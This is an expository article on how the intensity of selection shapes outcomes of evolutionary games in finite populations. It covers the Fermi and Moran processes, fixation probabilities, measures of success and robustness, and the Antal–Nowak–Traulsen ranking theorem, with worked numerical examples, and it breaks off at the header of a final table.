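# How the intensity of selection affects evolutionary game results in finite populations

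## Imitation in a finite population and what the intensity of selection measures

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s, and economists, physicists and social scientists have since taken it up. A game assigns a payoff to every combination of behaviours, or strategies. Strategies with higher payoffs tend to become more common, and this doesn't require anyone to reason about the game. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two interpretations of this process. In the genetic one, individuals inherit their strategies, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the cultural one, individuals imitate others who are doing well.

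People rarely copy only those with higher payoffs. Models use a single number, the intensity of selection β (also written w, δ or 1/K), to set how strongly payoffs affect who copies whom. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect, and the make-up of the population drifts at random. At very large β, when two strategies are compared, the one with the higher payoff is almost always chosen. At intermediate values, payoffs favor change in one direction, but chance may still move the population in another. In a finite population, the value of β can determine which strategy takes over, so a conclusion about cooperation that holds at one intensity may fail at another. Working out when this happens requires the games, the copying rule and the formula that connects them.

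### Four games

In a game with two strategies, A and B, an A player receives payoff a against another A player and b against a B player. A B player receives c against an A player and d against another B player. In most of the literature on cooperation, A means cooperating, B means defecting, and a is larger than d, so players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. The order of the four payoffs then determines what kind of dilemma the players face.

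In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The Stag Hunt is a coordination game, so the best choice is to match the other player. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. In the Snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) provides the example payoffs below, obtained for all three games by reordering the numbers 1 to 4.

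| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (a, b, c, d) | Outcome in an infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | c > a > d > b | 3, 1, 4, 2 | Everyone defects |
| Stag Hunt | a > c > d > b | 4, 1, 3, 2 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | c > a > b > d | 3, 2, 4, 1 | A stable mixture of both |
| Donation game | c > a > d > b, with a − c = b − d | 1, −1, 2, 0 | Everyone defects |

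The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, and a defector gives nothing. So a is the benefit minus the cost, b is minus the cost, c is the benefit, and d is zero. Switching from defection to cooperation loses a player exactly the cost, whatever the other player does. This property, known as equal gains from switching, makes the mathematics much easier. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first row also has this property, and is the donation game in the last row (benefit 2, cost 1) with 2 added to every payoff.

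### One act of imitation

Suppose the population has N members, of whom j use A and N − j use B. It is well mixed, meaning that any individual is equally likely to meet any other. Nobody plays against themselves, so an A player has j − 1 partners of its own kind and N − j of the other. The average payoffs are

π_A = [a(j − 1) + b(N − j)] / (N − 1)

π_B = [cj + d(N − j − 1)] / (N − 1)

In the donation game, the difference π_A − π_B is −(cost + benefit/(N − 1)) for every j. The second term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift, so each defector has one more cooperator among its partners than each cooperator does. This term vanishes in a large population.

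The Fermi process changes the population by at most one individual at a time. It draws a focal individual and a role model at random. If both use the same strategy, nothing changes. If they differ, the focal individual copies the role model with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)))

and otherwise keeps its own strategy. When the two payoffs are equal this is a coin toss. When the role model earns 1 more, the focal individual copies with probability 52.5% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 10. A worse-paid role model can also attract imitators, with the complementary probability.

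The function comes from statistical physics, where it gives the chance that a particle occupies an energy level at a given temperature. β takes the place of inverse temperature, so players copy almost at random when β is low and follow payoffs closely when it is high. The economist Lawrence Blume introduced a similar rule, called log-linear, into game theory in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). A player revising their strategy picks each available one with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), which for two strategies reduces to the formula above. *Population Games* (Blume 1995) traces this kind of random choice back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and lists random experimentation, random preferences and unmodelled limits on rationality as reasons for assuming it. Blume's players weigh their own options instead of copying others, so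 they can take up a strategy that nobody around them is using.

The imitation version dates from 1998. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, the physicists Szabó and Tőke let each player on a grid compare its total payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. They divided the payoff difference by a noise level K, so β = 1/K. Players still make irrational choices when the payoff difference is smaller than roughly K. Traulsen and colleagues later extended the rule to well-mixed populations of any finite size. The rule is still used, for example in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), where β is written as δ.

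Under weak selection, the limit of small β, the copying probability is approximately 1/2 + β × (payoff difference)/4, so the game only slightly disturbs random drift. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* uses this expansion for populations on networks. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* offers two interpretations of weak selection: the effects of the game may be small, or the game may be only one of many factors in an individual's success. Under strong selection, the limit of large β, the copying probability becomes a step function that depends only on which payoff is larger, not on the size of the difference. Chance still affects how long a change takes, because it determines who meets whom, but it no longer affects the direction of the change.

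### From single steps to takeover

For the number of A players to rise from j to j + 1, the focal individual must be a B player (probability (N − j)/N), the role model an A player (probability j/N), and the copying must succeed. A loss requires the opposite pairing. The probabilities of gaining and of losing one A player in a step are therefore

T⁺(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_A − π_B)))

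T⁻(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1 / (1 + exp(+β(π_A − π_B)))

Dividing the second by the first removes everything to do with meeting. Since (1 + exp(−y)) / (1 + exp(y)) equals exp(−y), what remains is

γ(j) = T⁻(j) / T⁺(j) = exp(−β(π_A − π_B))

Theorists like the Fermi rule because of this ratio. If A earns more than B when j individuals use A, γ(j) is below 1 and A is more likely to gain a user than to lose one.

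A strategy that has disappeared cannot come back by imitation, so unless mutation reintroduces it, the population must end with everyone using A or everyone using B. Write φ(j) for the chance that it ends with A, starting from j A players. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. From any state in between, one step leads down, leads up or changes nothing, which gives

φ(j) = T⁻(j) φ(j − 1) + [1 − T⁻(j) − T⁺(j)] φ(j) + T⁺(j) φ(j + 1)

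Collecting terms turns this into a statement about increments:

φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)]

Each extra A player thus raises the chance of takeover by γ(j) times as much as the previous one did. The first increment is φ(1) itself, the second is γ(1)φ(1), the third γ(1)γ(2)φ(1), and so on. All N increments must add up to 1, because they lead from φ(0) to φ(N). Solving for φ(1) gives the fixation probability, the chance that a single A mutant takes over a population of B players:

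ρ_A = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)]

If the population starts with i A players, φ(i) is the sum of the first i terms in that bracket divided by the sum of all N terms. At β = 0 every γ equals 1, so φ(i) = i/N and ρ_A = 1/N, which is the neutral benchmark.

The derivation so far works for any process that moves one individual at a time. The Fermi rule simplifies the products because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The product γ(1)⋯γ(k) becomes exp(−β × the sum of the payoff differences from j = 1 to j = k). The payoff difference is linear in j, so this sum is quadratic in k. Traulsen and colleagues replaced the remaining outer sum with an integral and obtained a closed formula for any β and any starting number. Even for N = 20, the formula agreed very well with their simulations, which used 10,000 runs per point.

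When the payoff difference is a constant Δ, no approximation is necessary:

φ(i) = (1 − exp(−βΔi)) / (1 − exp(−βΔN))

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table shows how small biases add up. With N = 20, Δ is −21/19, or about −1.11. At β = 0.19, a defector who compares itself with a cooperator switches 45% of the time, and a cooperator who compares itself with a defector switches 55% of the time. Each comparison is nearly random, but a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.36%, compared with 5% under neutral selection, and a population that starts half cooperative ends in full cooperation only 11% of the time.

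### The Moran process

The other standard model comes from population genetics. In each step of the Moran process, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. With fitnesses f_A and f_B, the chance of gaining an A player is

T⁺(j) = [j f_A / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)] × (N − j)/N

The chance of losing one has the same form with A and B swapped, so the ratio γ(j) is f_B / f_A. The fixation formula applies unchanged.

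Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues introduced an intensity of selection, w, to turn payoffs into fitness in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. They set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w runs from 0 (the game is irrelevant) to 1 (fitness equals payoff). Only ratios of fitness matter, so we can divide by 1 − w and write fitness equivalently as 1 + β × payoff, with β = w/(1 − w).

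With linear fitness, β must stay small enough to keep fitness positive if payoffs can be negative. The level of payoffs also matters, not just the difference between them. With β = 1 and payoffs of 2 for A and 1 for B, the ratio f_B / f_A is 2/3. Adding 10 to both payoffs changes it to 12/13, which is much closer to neutral. Under the Fermi rule, the ratio is exp(−1), about 0.37, in both cases. Linear fitness also never reaches the strong limit. When Traulsen and colleagues set w = 1, its maximum, the chance of takeover still rose smoothly with the starting number of cooperators in all three of their dilemmas.

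Exponential fitness, exp(β × payoff), removes both problems. The ratio f_B / f_A becomes exp(−β(π_A − π_B)), the same as in the Fermi process, so the two processes have identical fixation probabilities at every β and differ only in speed. Exponential fitness also links the rules on networks. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), a player copies a neighbour with probability proportional to the neighbour's share of the pair's combined fitness, and exponential fitness turns this into the Fermi rule.

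Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the fixation probability of a mutant with constant relative fitness r as (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N). This is the constant-difference formula above with r = exp(βΔ), so the payoff difference in the donation game can be expressed as a relative fitness. At β = 0.19, the lone cooperator in the example has the same fixation probability as a mutant whose fitness is 81% of everyone else's.

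### β and the scale of payoffs

A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of the payoffs are known. In the Fermi rule, β only multiplies the payoff difference, so multiplying every payoff by λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ. If an experimenter records payoffs in cents instead of dollars, every payoff is 100 times larger, and β must be divided by 100 to describe the same behavior. The same equivalence holds for exponential fitness and for linear fitness of the form 1 + β × payoff.

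The effective β also depends on whether a model sums or averages payoffs, which is easy to overlook. Traulsen and Hauert average each player's payoff over its partners, as do Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) in *Universality of weak selection*. The 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues sums the payoffs instead. A player in a well-mixed population has N − 1 partners, so summed payoffs are N − 1 times as large as averaged ones, and the effective β is larger by the same factor. The β of 0.19 in the worked example is the 2006 paper's β of 0.01, converted to averaged payoffs for N = 20.

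They describe that value as very weak selection, and each single comparison is indeed nearly random. But whether weak-selection formulas apply depends on the population size as well as β. Wu and colleagues state the condition, for averaged payoffs, as Nβ being much smaller than 1, and here Nβ is 3.8. Traulsen and Hauert's weak-selection formula for the donation game gives the lone cooperator a takeover probability of about −5%, which is impossible, while the exact value, as above, is 0.36%.

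Summing payoffs also makes the effect of a given β depend on population size. If β stays at 0.01 with summed payoffs and the population grows to 1,000, the equivalent β for averaged payoffs rises to 9.99, and an average advantage of 1 decides practically every comparison. Varying N in such a model while holding β fixed therefore also varies the strength of selection. On a grid, the number of games per player has the same effect. Szabó and Tőke's players sum their payoffs over games against four neighbours and one against themselves, so their β is equivalent to one five times as large for averaged payoffs.

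### Why β matters more when the population is finite

In an infinite population chance averages out. The standard description is the replicator equation, in which the share x of A players changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

Multiplying the payoff difference by β changes how fast x moves, but not the values it passes through or where it ends up. Nowak and colleagues write that the intensity of selection "cancels out" there.

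The Fermi process leads to almost the same equation. Traulsen and colleagues show that for large N the expected change in x is x(1 − x) × tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2), plus a random term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same sign as its argument, so for any positive β the share of A rises where A earns more, falls where it earns less, and stays constant where the payoffs are equal. For small β the expression reduces to the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. At larger β the speed-up is uneven because the tanh levels off, but with only two strategies x moves along a line and still reaches the same equilibrium.

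With finite N the random term remains, and it can move the population against the direction of selection, more or less often depending on β. In the Stag Hunt from the table, with N = 20, the two strategies earn the same when 11 individuals cooperate. Selection favours defection below that number and cooperation above it. An infinite population would always reach the outcome that selection favours at its starting point. In the finite population, eight cooperators have a 40% chance of taking over at β = 0, because they are 40% of the population. By the fixation formula, their chance is 9% at β = 1.9 (averaged payoffs) and falls towards zero as β increases further. For 14 cooperators, the chance rises from 70% to 91% over the same range. The infinite-population prediction is thus the strong-selection limit of the finite one. At lower β, a population that starts on either side of the boundary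 can reach either outcome.

The Snowdrift game departs further from its infinite counterpart. The replicator equation predicts that cooperators and defectors coexist forever at any positive intensity. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of them, though this may take extremely long at high β. The value of β also affects which one is likely to survive. Starting from half and half with N = 20, cooperators win 50% of the time at β = 0. Traulsen and colleagues found that they win about 15% of the time at an intensity equivalent to β = 0.95 for averaged payoffs, and about 2% at double that. Cooperators win less often because the two payoffs are equal at nine cooperators, not ten. Stronger selection holds the population more tightly around nine, and from there cooperators are more likely to have a long run of bad luck that eliminates them than the slightly longer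 run of good luck they would need to win. The starting mix then hardly matters. At the lower of the two intensities, cooperators have roughly the same chance of winning from any starting share between 25% and 75%.

In these examples β changes the odds of an outcome, but it can also change whether selection favors a strategy. Nowak and colleagues considered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a single player of tit-for-tat, who cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, appears among players who always defect. They asked whether tit-for-tat's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N, the chance for a strategy that spreads by luck alone. In small populations it was lower than 1/N at every intensity, and in somewhat larger ones it was higher at every intensity. In populations larger still, with the payoffs and population size held fixed, it was higher than 1/N only when the intensity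 was below a threshold.

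## What it means for a strategy to succeed and for a result to be robust

Nowak and colleagues applied the 1/N benchmark to tit-for-tat, but it is only one measure of success. Other theorists compare a strategy with its rival or calculate how common it is in the long run. A strategy can succeed by one measure and fail by another in the same game at the same selection intensity β, so a claim that it succeeds at every intensity means little unless the author specifies the measure.

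### Measures of success

In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) call an A mutant beneficial if ρ_A exceeds the benchmark 1/N. This definition doesn't depend on how a B mutant would fare among A players.

The comparison with the rival, ρ_A > ρ_B, does take that reverse invasion into account. Suppose mutations are so rare that each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using A or everyone using B, and occasionally switches. Over a long period it must switch from B to A as often as from A to B. If mutants of both kinds appear equally often, this means

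(time at all-B) × ρ_A = (time at all-A) × ρ_B

The population therefore spends a fraction ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B) of its time at all-A, which is more than half when ρ_A > ρ_B. Maciejewski and colleagues add that on some networks A and B mutants appear at different rates, and the comparison must then account for those rates too.

A strategy's fixation probability can exceed the neutral benchmark of 1/N and still be lower than its rival's. With the Snowdrift payoffs from the table above, N = 20 and β = 1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 7% and a lone defector with probability 53%, both above the neutral 5%. Each strategy does well while it is rare, so each invades easily. In a coordination game, each does badly while it is rare, and both can fall below the benchmark. In a well-mixed donation game, equal gains from switching always put one strategy above 1/N and the other below it. Theorists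 still derive the conditions for exceeding the benchmark and for exceeding the rival separately, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) does for weak selection.

With more frequent mutation, a new mutant can appear while the last one is still spreading. The population is then usually a mixture, and fixation is no longer a useful way to describe it, as *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) points out. Abundance is still useful. In *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008), Antal, Traulsen and colleagues take selection to favour a strategy in a game with n strategies if its abundance exceeds 1/n, which is every strategy's abundance at β = 0. They assume that a mutant's strategy is chosen at random from the n strategies, so mutation pulls every share towards 1/n. In the long run, the average effects of mutation and selection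 must cancel, so a strategy's abundance can exceed 1/n only if selection increases its share on average. This holds at any β.

Having more than the average share is different from having more than a particular rival, or more than every rival. If three strategies have shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, selection favours the second because its share is above the average of one third, even though the first is more abundant. If the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, selection opposes the second because its share is below one third, even though it is more abundant than the third. With only two strategies these distinctions disappear, because a share above one half is also the larger share. If mutation is also rare, the more abundant strategy has the higher fixation probability. Allen and Tarnita proved a general result of this kind in 2014. According to *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with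 arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018), they defined three criteria of success for two competing types and showed that they coincide when mutation is rare.

### A worked example

Let a = 5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2, in a population of 20 with averaged payoffs and the Fermi rule. This is a coordination game. A is payoff-dominant, since two A players get 5 each and two B players get 2, and it is also risk-dominant, since 5 + 1 exceeds 1 + 2. With j players using A, the average payoffs are

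π_A = [5(j − 1) + (20 − j)] / 19 = (4j + 15) / 19

π_B = [j + 2(19 − j)] / 19 = (38 − j) / 19

and the difference is

π_A − π_B = (5j − 23) / 19

A earns less than B while it has four users or fewer, and more from five upwards. The fixation formula needs the running total of these differences from j = 1 to j = k, which is

S(k) = k(5k − 41) / 38

The total starts at −0.95, reaches its lowest value of −2.21 at k = 4, turns positive at k = 9 and ends at S(19) = 27. Under the Fermi rule the product γ(1)⋯γ(k) equals exp(−βS(k)), so

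ρ_A = 1 / [1 + exp(−βS(1)) + exp(−βS(2)) + … + exp(−βS(19))]

When β is 0, every exponential equals 1. As β increases, the first eight exponentials, where S(k) is negative, grow slowly at first and then quickly, and the last eleven shrink towards zero.

B's fixation probability needs no second sum. A lone B mutant among 19 A players takes over with probability 1 − φ(19). This is the last of the 20 increments that lead from φ(0) to φ(20), and it equals ρ_A × γ(1)⋯γ(19). Hence ρ_B = ρ_A × exp(−27β), or

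ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(27β)

*Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) gives the general exponent as β × [(a + b − c − d)N/2 − a + d]. Here the bracket is 30 − 3 = 27, which matches.

| β | First 8 exponentials | Last 11 exponentials | Whole bracket | ρ_A | ρ_B | Time at all-A (rare mutation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 50% |
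| 0.01 | 8.12 | 9.79 | 18.91 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 9.31 | 4.46 | 14.77 | 0.068 | 0.0045 | 94% |
| 1 | 42.74 | 0.50 | 44.24 | 0.023 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | almost 100% |

By the benchmark comparison, selection favours A at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 but opposes it at β = 1, where the first few A players rarely survive their initial disadvantage. Compared with B, A is ahead at every positive β, as the risk-dominant strategy always is in a large population under this rule. At β = 1 both strategies are below the benchmark, but B is much further below it.

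The benchmark comparison can also reverse when the population grows. In *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, Sample and Allen (2016) studied the Moran process with linear fitness under weak selection in large populations. They found that the condition for ρ_A > 1/N depends on which limit is taken first. It is a + 2b > c + 2d if β becomes small first, and b > d with a + b ≥ c + d if N becomes large first. (Both conditions leave some ties aside.) The example meets the first condition, since 7 > 5, but not the second, since b < d. So however small β is, a large enough population brings ρ_A below 1/N. For ρ_A > ρ_B, Sample and Allen obtained the condition a + b > c + d in either order.

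### Absolute and relative criteria at any β

When β is not small, "selection favours A" is also ambiguous. It may mean that A does better than it would without selection, or that A would do better if selection were slightly stronger. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, distinguish these meanings and apply each to A's fixation probability (an absolute criterion) and to how A does compared with B (a relative one), which gives four criteria. In the table, a prime marks the slope with respect to β, and the last column applies each criterion to the worked example.

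| Criterion | Condition | Meaning | Holds in the example for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁰ | ρ_A(β) > ρ_A(0) | Takeover by A is likelier than at β = 0 | β between 0 and 0.50 |
| A′ | ρ_A′(β) > 0 | A slightly higher β would make takeover by A likelier | β below 0.16 |
| R⁰ | ρ_A(β) > ρ_B(β) | With rare mutation, more than half the time is spent at all-A | Every β above 0 |
| R′ | ρ_A′(β)ρ_B(β) > ρ_A(β)ρ_B′(β) | A slightly higher β would increase the time at all-A | Every β |

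At β = 0.3, ρ_A is 0.064. This is higher than at β = 0, so A⁰ holds, but stronger selection would lower it, so A′ fails. A′ and R′ are useful to someone who can change how closely people follow payoffs, for instance by publishing everyone's earnings, while A⁰ and R⁰ matter more to someone who takes β as given. McAvoy and colleagues note that when β is large, A⁰ compares two very different processes, because one has substantial differences in reproduction and the other has none.

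Under weak selection the four criteria reduce to two. When β is close to zero, a fixation probability is nearly a straight line:

ρ_A(β) ≈ 1/N + β × ρ_A′(0)

For small positive β, criterion A⁰ (ρ_A > 1/N) holds exactly when the slope ρ_A′(0) is positive. A′ reduces to the same condition because the slope at such a β is almost the same as the slope at zero. The relative criteria also coincide. The gap between ρ_A and ρ_B is about β × [ρ_A′(0) − ρ_B′(0)], so R⁰ requires ρ_A′(0) > ρ_B′(0). R′ reduces to the same inequality because both fixation probabilities in it are close to 1/N and cancel. The curvature matters only when ρ_A′(0) is zero, for the A criteria, or when the two slopes are equal, for the R criteria.

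In the example, the slopes at β = 0 are 0.3 for A and −1.05 for B. The linear approximation gives ρ_A = 0.053 at β = 0.01, which is correct to three decimals. It gives 0.08 instead of the correct 0.068 at β = 0.1, and 0.35 instead of 0.023 at β = 1. At β = 1, the slope at zero is no longer useful for judging any of the absolute criteria.

The absolute criteria can still fail only in a limited pattern, at least in a well-mixed population. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, differentiated the fixation formula for two strategies. In the notation of the example, the slope is

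ρ_A′(β) = ρ_A(β)² × [S(1)exp(−βS(1)) + … + S(19)exp(−βS(19))]

Raising β lowers every term in the bracket, or leaves it at zero, whatever the sign of S(k). The bracket can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so ρ_A either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises to a single peak and then falls. In the example, ρ_A peaks at 0.069 near β = 0.16, drops below 1/20 just above β = 0.50, and stays below it at all higher intensities. A mutant that starts below the benchmark at small β also stays below it as β increases. These results do not always hold on networks, where McAvoy and colleagues found a case with two peaks.

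### Four claims about robustness

Calling a result robust to β may mean that selection pushes in the same direction at every intensity considered. In the example, ρ_A stays above the benchmark from β = 0.01 to 0.5, but not over the whole range from 0.01 to 1. Whether the result is robust therefore depends as much on the range of β as on the measure. A study that stopped at β = 0.1 would show A's advantage over the benchmark growing throughout, with no sign of the later reversal.

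The claim may instead concern the ranking of strategies. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* treats a weak-selection result as qualitatively valid at higher β if the order of the strategies by abundance stays the same. The example meets that standard at every β. With three or more strategies, an unchanged ranking does not guarantee an unchanged direction for each strategy. If the shares move from 50%, 35% and 15% to 80%, 15% and 5%, the ranking is the same, but the second strategy falls from above the average of one third to well below it.

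It is a stronger claim to say that a strategy's share stays at a similar level as β changes than to say that the ranking stays the same, and predicting how much cooperation there will be requires the stronger claim. When mutation is rare, A's share of the time in the example is 1 / (1 + exp(−27β)). It rises from 57% at β = 0.01 to 94% at β = 0.1, although the ranking never changes. From β = 0.2 upwards it stays between 99.5% and 100%, so the level is robust over that range too. A claim about the level needs a lower limit on β because every strategy has the same share at β = 0, but the ranking can hold for every β > 0.

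Two selection intensities may also lead to the same long-run outcome after very different waits. When mutation is rare, the average number of A mutants that must appear in an all-B population before one takes over is 1/ρ_A. In the example, this is 19 at β = 0.01, 15 at β = 0.1, 44 at β = 1 and 288 at β = 2. The average number of B mutants needed to return the population from all-A to all-B is 25 at β = 0.01, 220 at β = 0.1 and about 24 trillion at β = 1. A population at β = 0.01 therefore moves back and forth regularly, and its long-run average fairly describes what an observer would see. At β = 1, a population that has reached all-A will, for practical purposes, never leave.

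In coordination games under strong selection, both fixation probabilities are very small, and Antal, Nowak and Traulsen caution that the population may then take a very long time to produce a representative sample of its long-run behaviour. Until it does, the starting point can matter more than the ranking. McAvoy and colleagues similarly note that their own criteria all describe the long term, but that under stronger selection a population can linger in a temporary mixed state, which may be more relevant than the long-run outcome.

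Theorists measure how long a takeover lasts by the conditional fixation time, the average number of steps from the mutant's appearance to full takeover, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*, show that as selection in the mutant's favour gets stronger, this time can peak at an intermediate β, so a mutant with an advantage can take longer than a neutral one.

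The copying rule also affects the number of steps, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows for the Moran and Fermi processes. At β = 0 and N = 20, a successful mutant needs an average of 380 steps in the Moran process and 760 in the Fermi process, because half of the Fermi comparisons between unlike players end without copying.

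## Two strategies: why the ranking does not depend on intensity

In the worked example above, A stayed ahead of B at every positive β because ρ_A / ρ_B equalled exp(27β). A different β changes the size of the exponent but not its sign. That calculation assumed the Fermi rule and rare mutation. In *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, Antal and colleagues proved that the ranking is just as stable when mutation is frequent, and under many other copying rules. In the long run, A is more abundant than B exactly when

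a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

The same condition applies at every β above zero and every mutation rate between 0 and 1, provided that an A player is as likely to mutate into B as a B player is to mutate into A.

The condition compares the payoffs of the two strategies when N/2 individuals use each. An A player then has N/2 − 1 partners who use A and N/2 who use B, and its total payoff is half of the left-hand side. A B player's total payoff is half of the right-hand side. So the more abundant strategy is the one with the higher payoff when the population is evenly split, whatever its payoff at other proportions. Antal and colleagues point out, for instance, that it makes no difference whether a lone A player among B players is worse off than a lone B player among A players.

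### The symmetry proof

Write Δ(j) for the payoff difference π_A − π_B when j individuals use A. The proof compares each state of the population with its mirror image, in which N − j individuals use A. Adding the two payoff differences gives

Δ(j) + Δ(N − j) = [a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)] / (N − 1)

j cancels out, so the sum is the same for every pair of mirrored states. Suppose first that the two sides of the condition are equal. Then the sum is zero, so Δ(N − j) = −Δ(j). For example, A's advantage over B when five individuals use A equals B's advantage over A when five individuals use B.

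The next step brings in mutation. With probability μ, the focal individual picks A or B at random, and otherwise it compares payoffs by the Fermi rule. The chances of gaining and losing an A player become

T⁺(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × (1 − μ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ(j))) + ((N − j)/N) × μ/2

T⁻(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × (1 − μ) / (1 + exp(+βΔ(j))) + (j/N) × μ/2

If we replace j with N − j in the second line, and Δ(N − j) with −Δ(j), we get the first line. So T⁻(N − j) = T⁺(j), and the process stays the same if we swap the labels A and B.

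Now let p_j be the fraction of time, over a long period, that the population has j users of A. The number of A players changes by at most one per step, so the population must move from j to j + 1 as often as it moves back:

p_j × T⁺(j) = p_{j+1} × T⁻(j + 1)

These equations, together with the requirement that the fractions add up to 1, have only one solution. Swapping the names A and B leaves the equations unchanged, so it also leaves the solution unchanged, which means p_j = p_{N−j}. The population therefore spends as much time with 5 users of A as with 5 users of B, and on average each strategy has half the population.

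If the left-hand side is larger, we can lower the payoff b until the two sides are equal. Both strategies then have an abundance of one half. Raising b back to its original value increases Δ(j) in every mixed population, which makes the number of A players more likely to rise and less likely to fall. Every ratio p_{j+1} / p_j increases, so the population spends more time in states with many A players, and the abundance of A rises above one half. If the right-hand side is larger, the same argument, with b first raised to make the sides equal and then lowered back, shows that the abundance of A is below one half.

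The proof assumes that payoffs are additive, meaning that a player's payoff is the sum or average of what it receives from each partner separately. This makes Δ(j) linear in j, which lets j cancel from the sum. The proof also assumes that the dynamics depend on payoffs only through the difference between A's and B's payoffs. The Fermi rule meets this requirement, but the proof does not use its exponential form. Any rule in which the chance of copying increases with the payoff difference also meets the requirement.

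Two extreme cases show why the ranking depends on the payoffs at the even split. When μ is close to 1, random choices keep the population near one half A, so only the payoffs there affect the ranking. When mutation is rare, the ranking under the Fermi rule depends on the sum of the payoff differences Δ(j) from j = 1 to N − 1, as in the worked example. Since Δ(j) is linear in j, that sum is N − 1 times the value of Δ at the even split.

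### Risk dominance as a selection criterion

Dividing the condition by N gives

a(1 − 2/N) + b > c + d(1 − 2/N)

In a large population the terms with 2/N disappear, leaving a + b > c + d, the definition of risk dominance. The name comes from two-player games, where a player who doesn't know what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects a higher payoff from the risk-dominant strategy. Individuals in an evolving population don't have to reason this way, but when the population is evenly split, each is equally likely to meet an opponent playing either strategy.

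The 2/N correction arises because individuals do not play against themselves. If they did, plain risk dominance would be the exact criterion at every population size. In small populations, the correction can be large enough for a change in population size to reverse the ranking, which a change in β cannot do. Antal and colleagues give a Snowdrift game with a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, in which B is more abundant in populations of up to 17, A is more abundant from 19 upwards, and the two are equal at 18. With only two individuals, the condition reduces to b > c. The strategy that earns more when the two meet is then more abundant, even if it would be the worse choice against either opponent in a large population.

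Economists reached the same condition earlier with a different model. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population in which the strategy with the higher payoff always expands and only mutation is random. Take a coordination game with a = 5, b = 0, c = 4, d = 2 and N = 20. A is payoff-dominant, but B is risk-dominant because 4 + 2 exceeds 5 + 0. When j individuals play A, A's payoff minus B's is (3j − 43)/19, which is negative up to j = 14 and positive from j = 15. A population at all-B can therefore switch to all-A only if 15 individuals mutate to A at about the same time, while the reverse switch needs just 6 mutations to B. When mutations are rare, 6 at once are far more likely than 15, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-B.

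Under the Fermi rule, a single mutant can be enough to take over the population, because chance can carry its descendants through the states where they earn less. The outcome then depends on the size of these disadvantages as well as their number. They add up to 15.1 for A, over the states from j = 1 to 14, and to 2.1 for B, over the states from j = 15 to 19. The difference, 13, gives the exponent in ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(−13β). In a game with additive payoffs, counting mutations and adding up payoffs must give the same winner. The payoff difference changes by the same amount at every step, so the strategy that has to pass through more states where it earns less also has the larger total disadvantage.

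The two models differ greatly in how long the population takes to switch between strategies. With error-free selection, the wait for enough simultaneous mutations grows exponentially with population size. With noisy selection, the population may switch much sooner, and the theorem of Antal and colleagues extends the criterion to this case.

### Same ranking, different levels

The theorem determines which strategy is ahead but not by how much. The table gives the share of time that a population of 20 spends with everyone playing A when mutation is rare. The donation game has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and the coordination game is the one just described.

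| β | Donation game: time in full cooperation | Coordination game: time at the payoff-dominant outcome |
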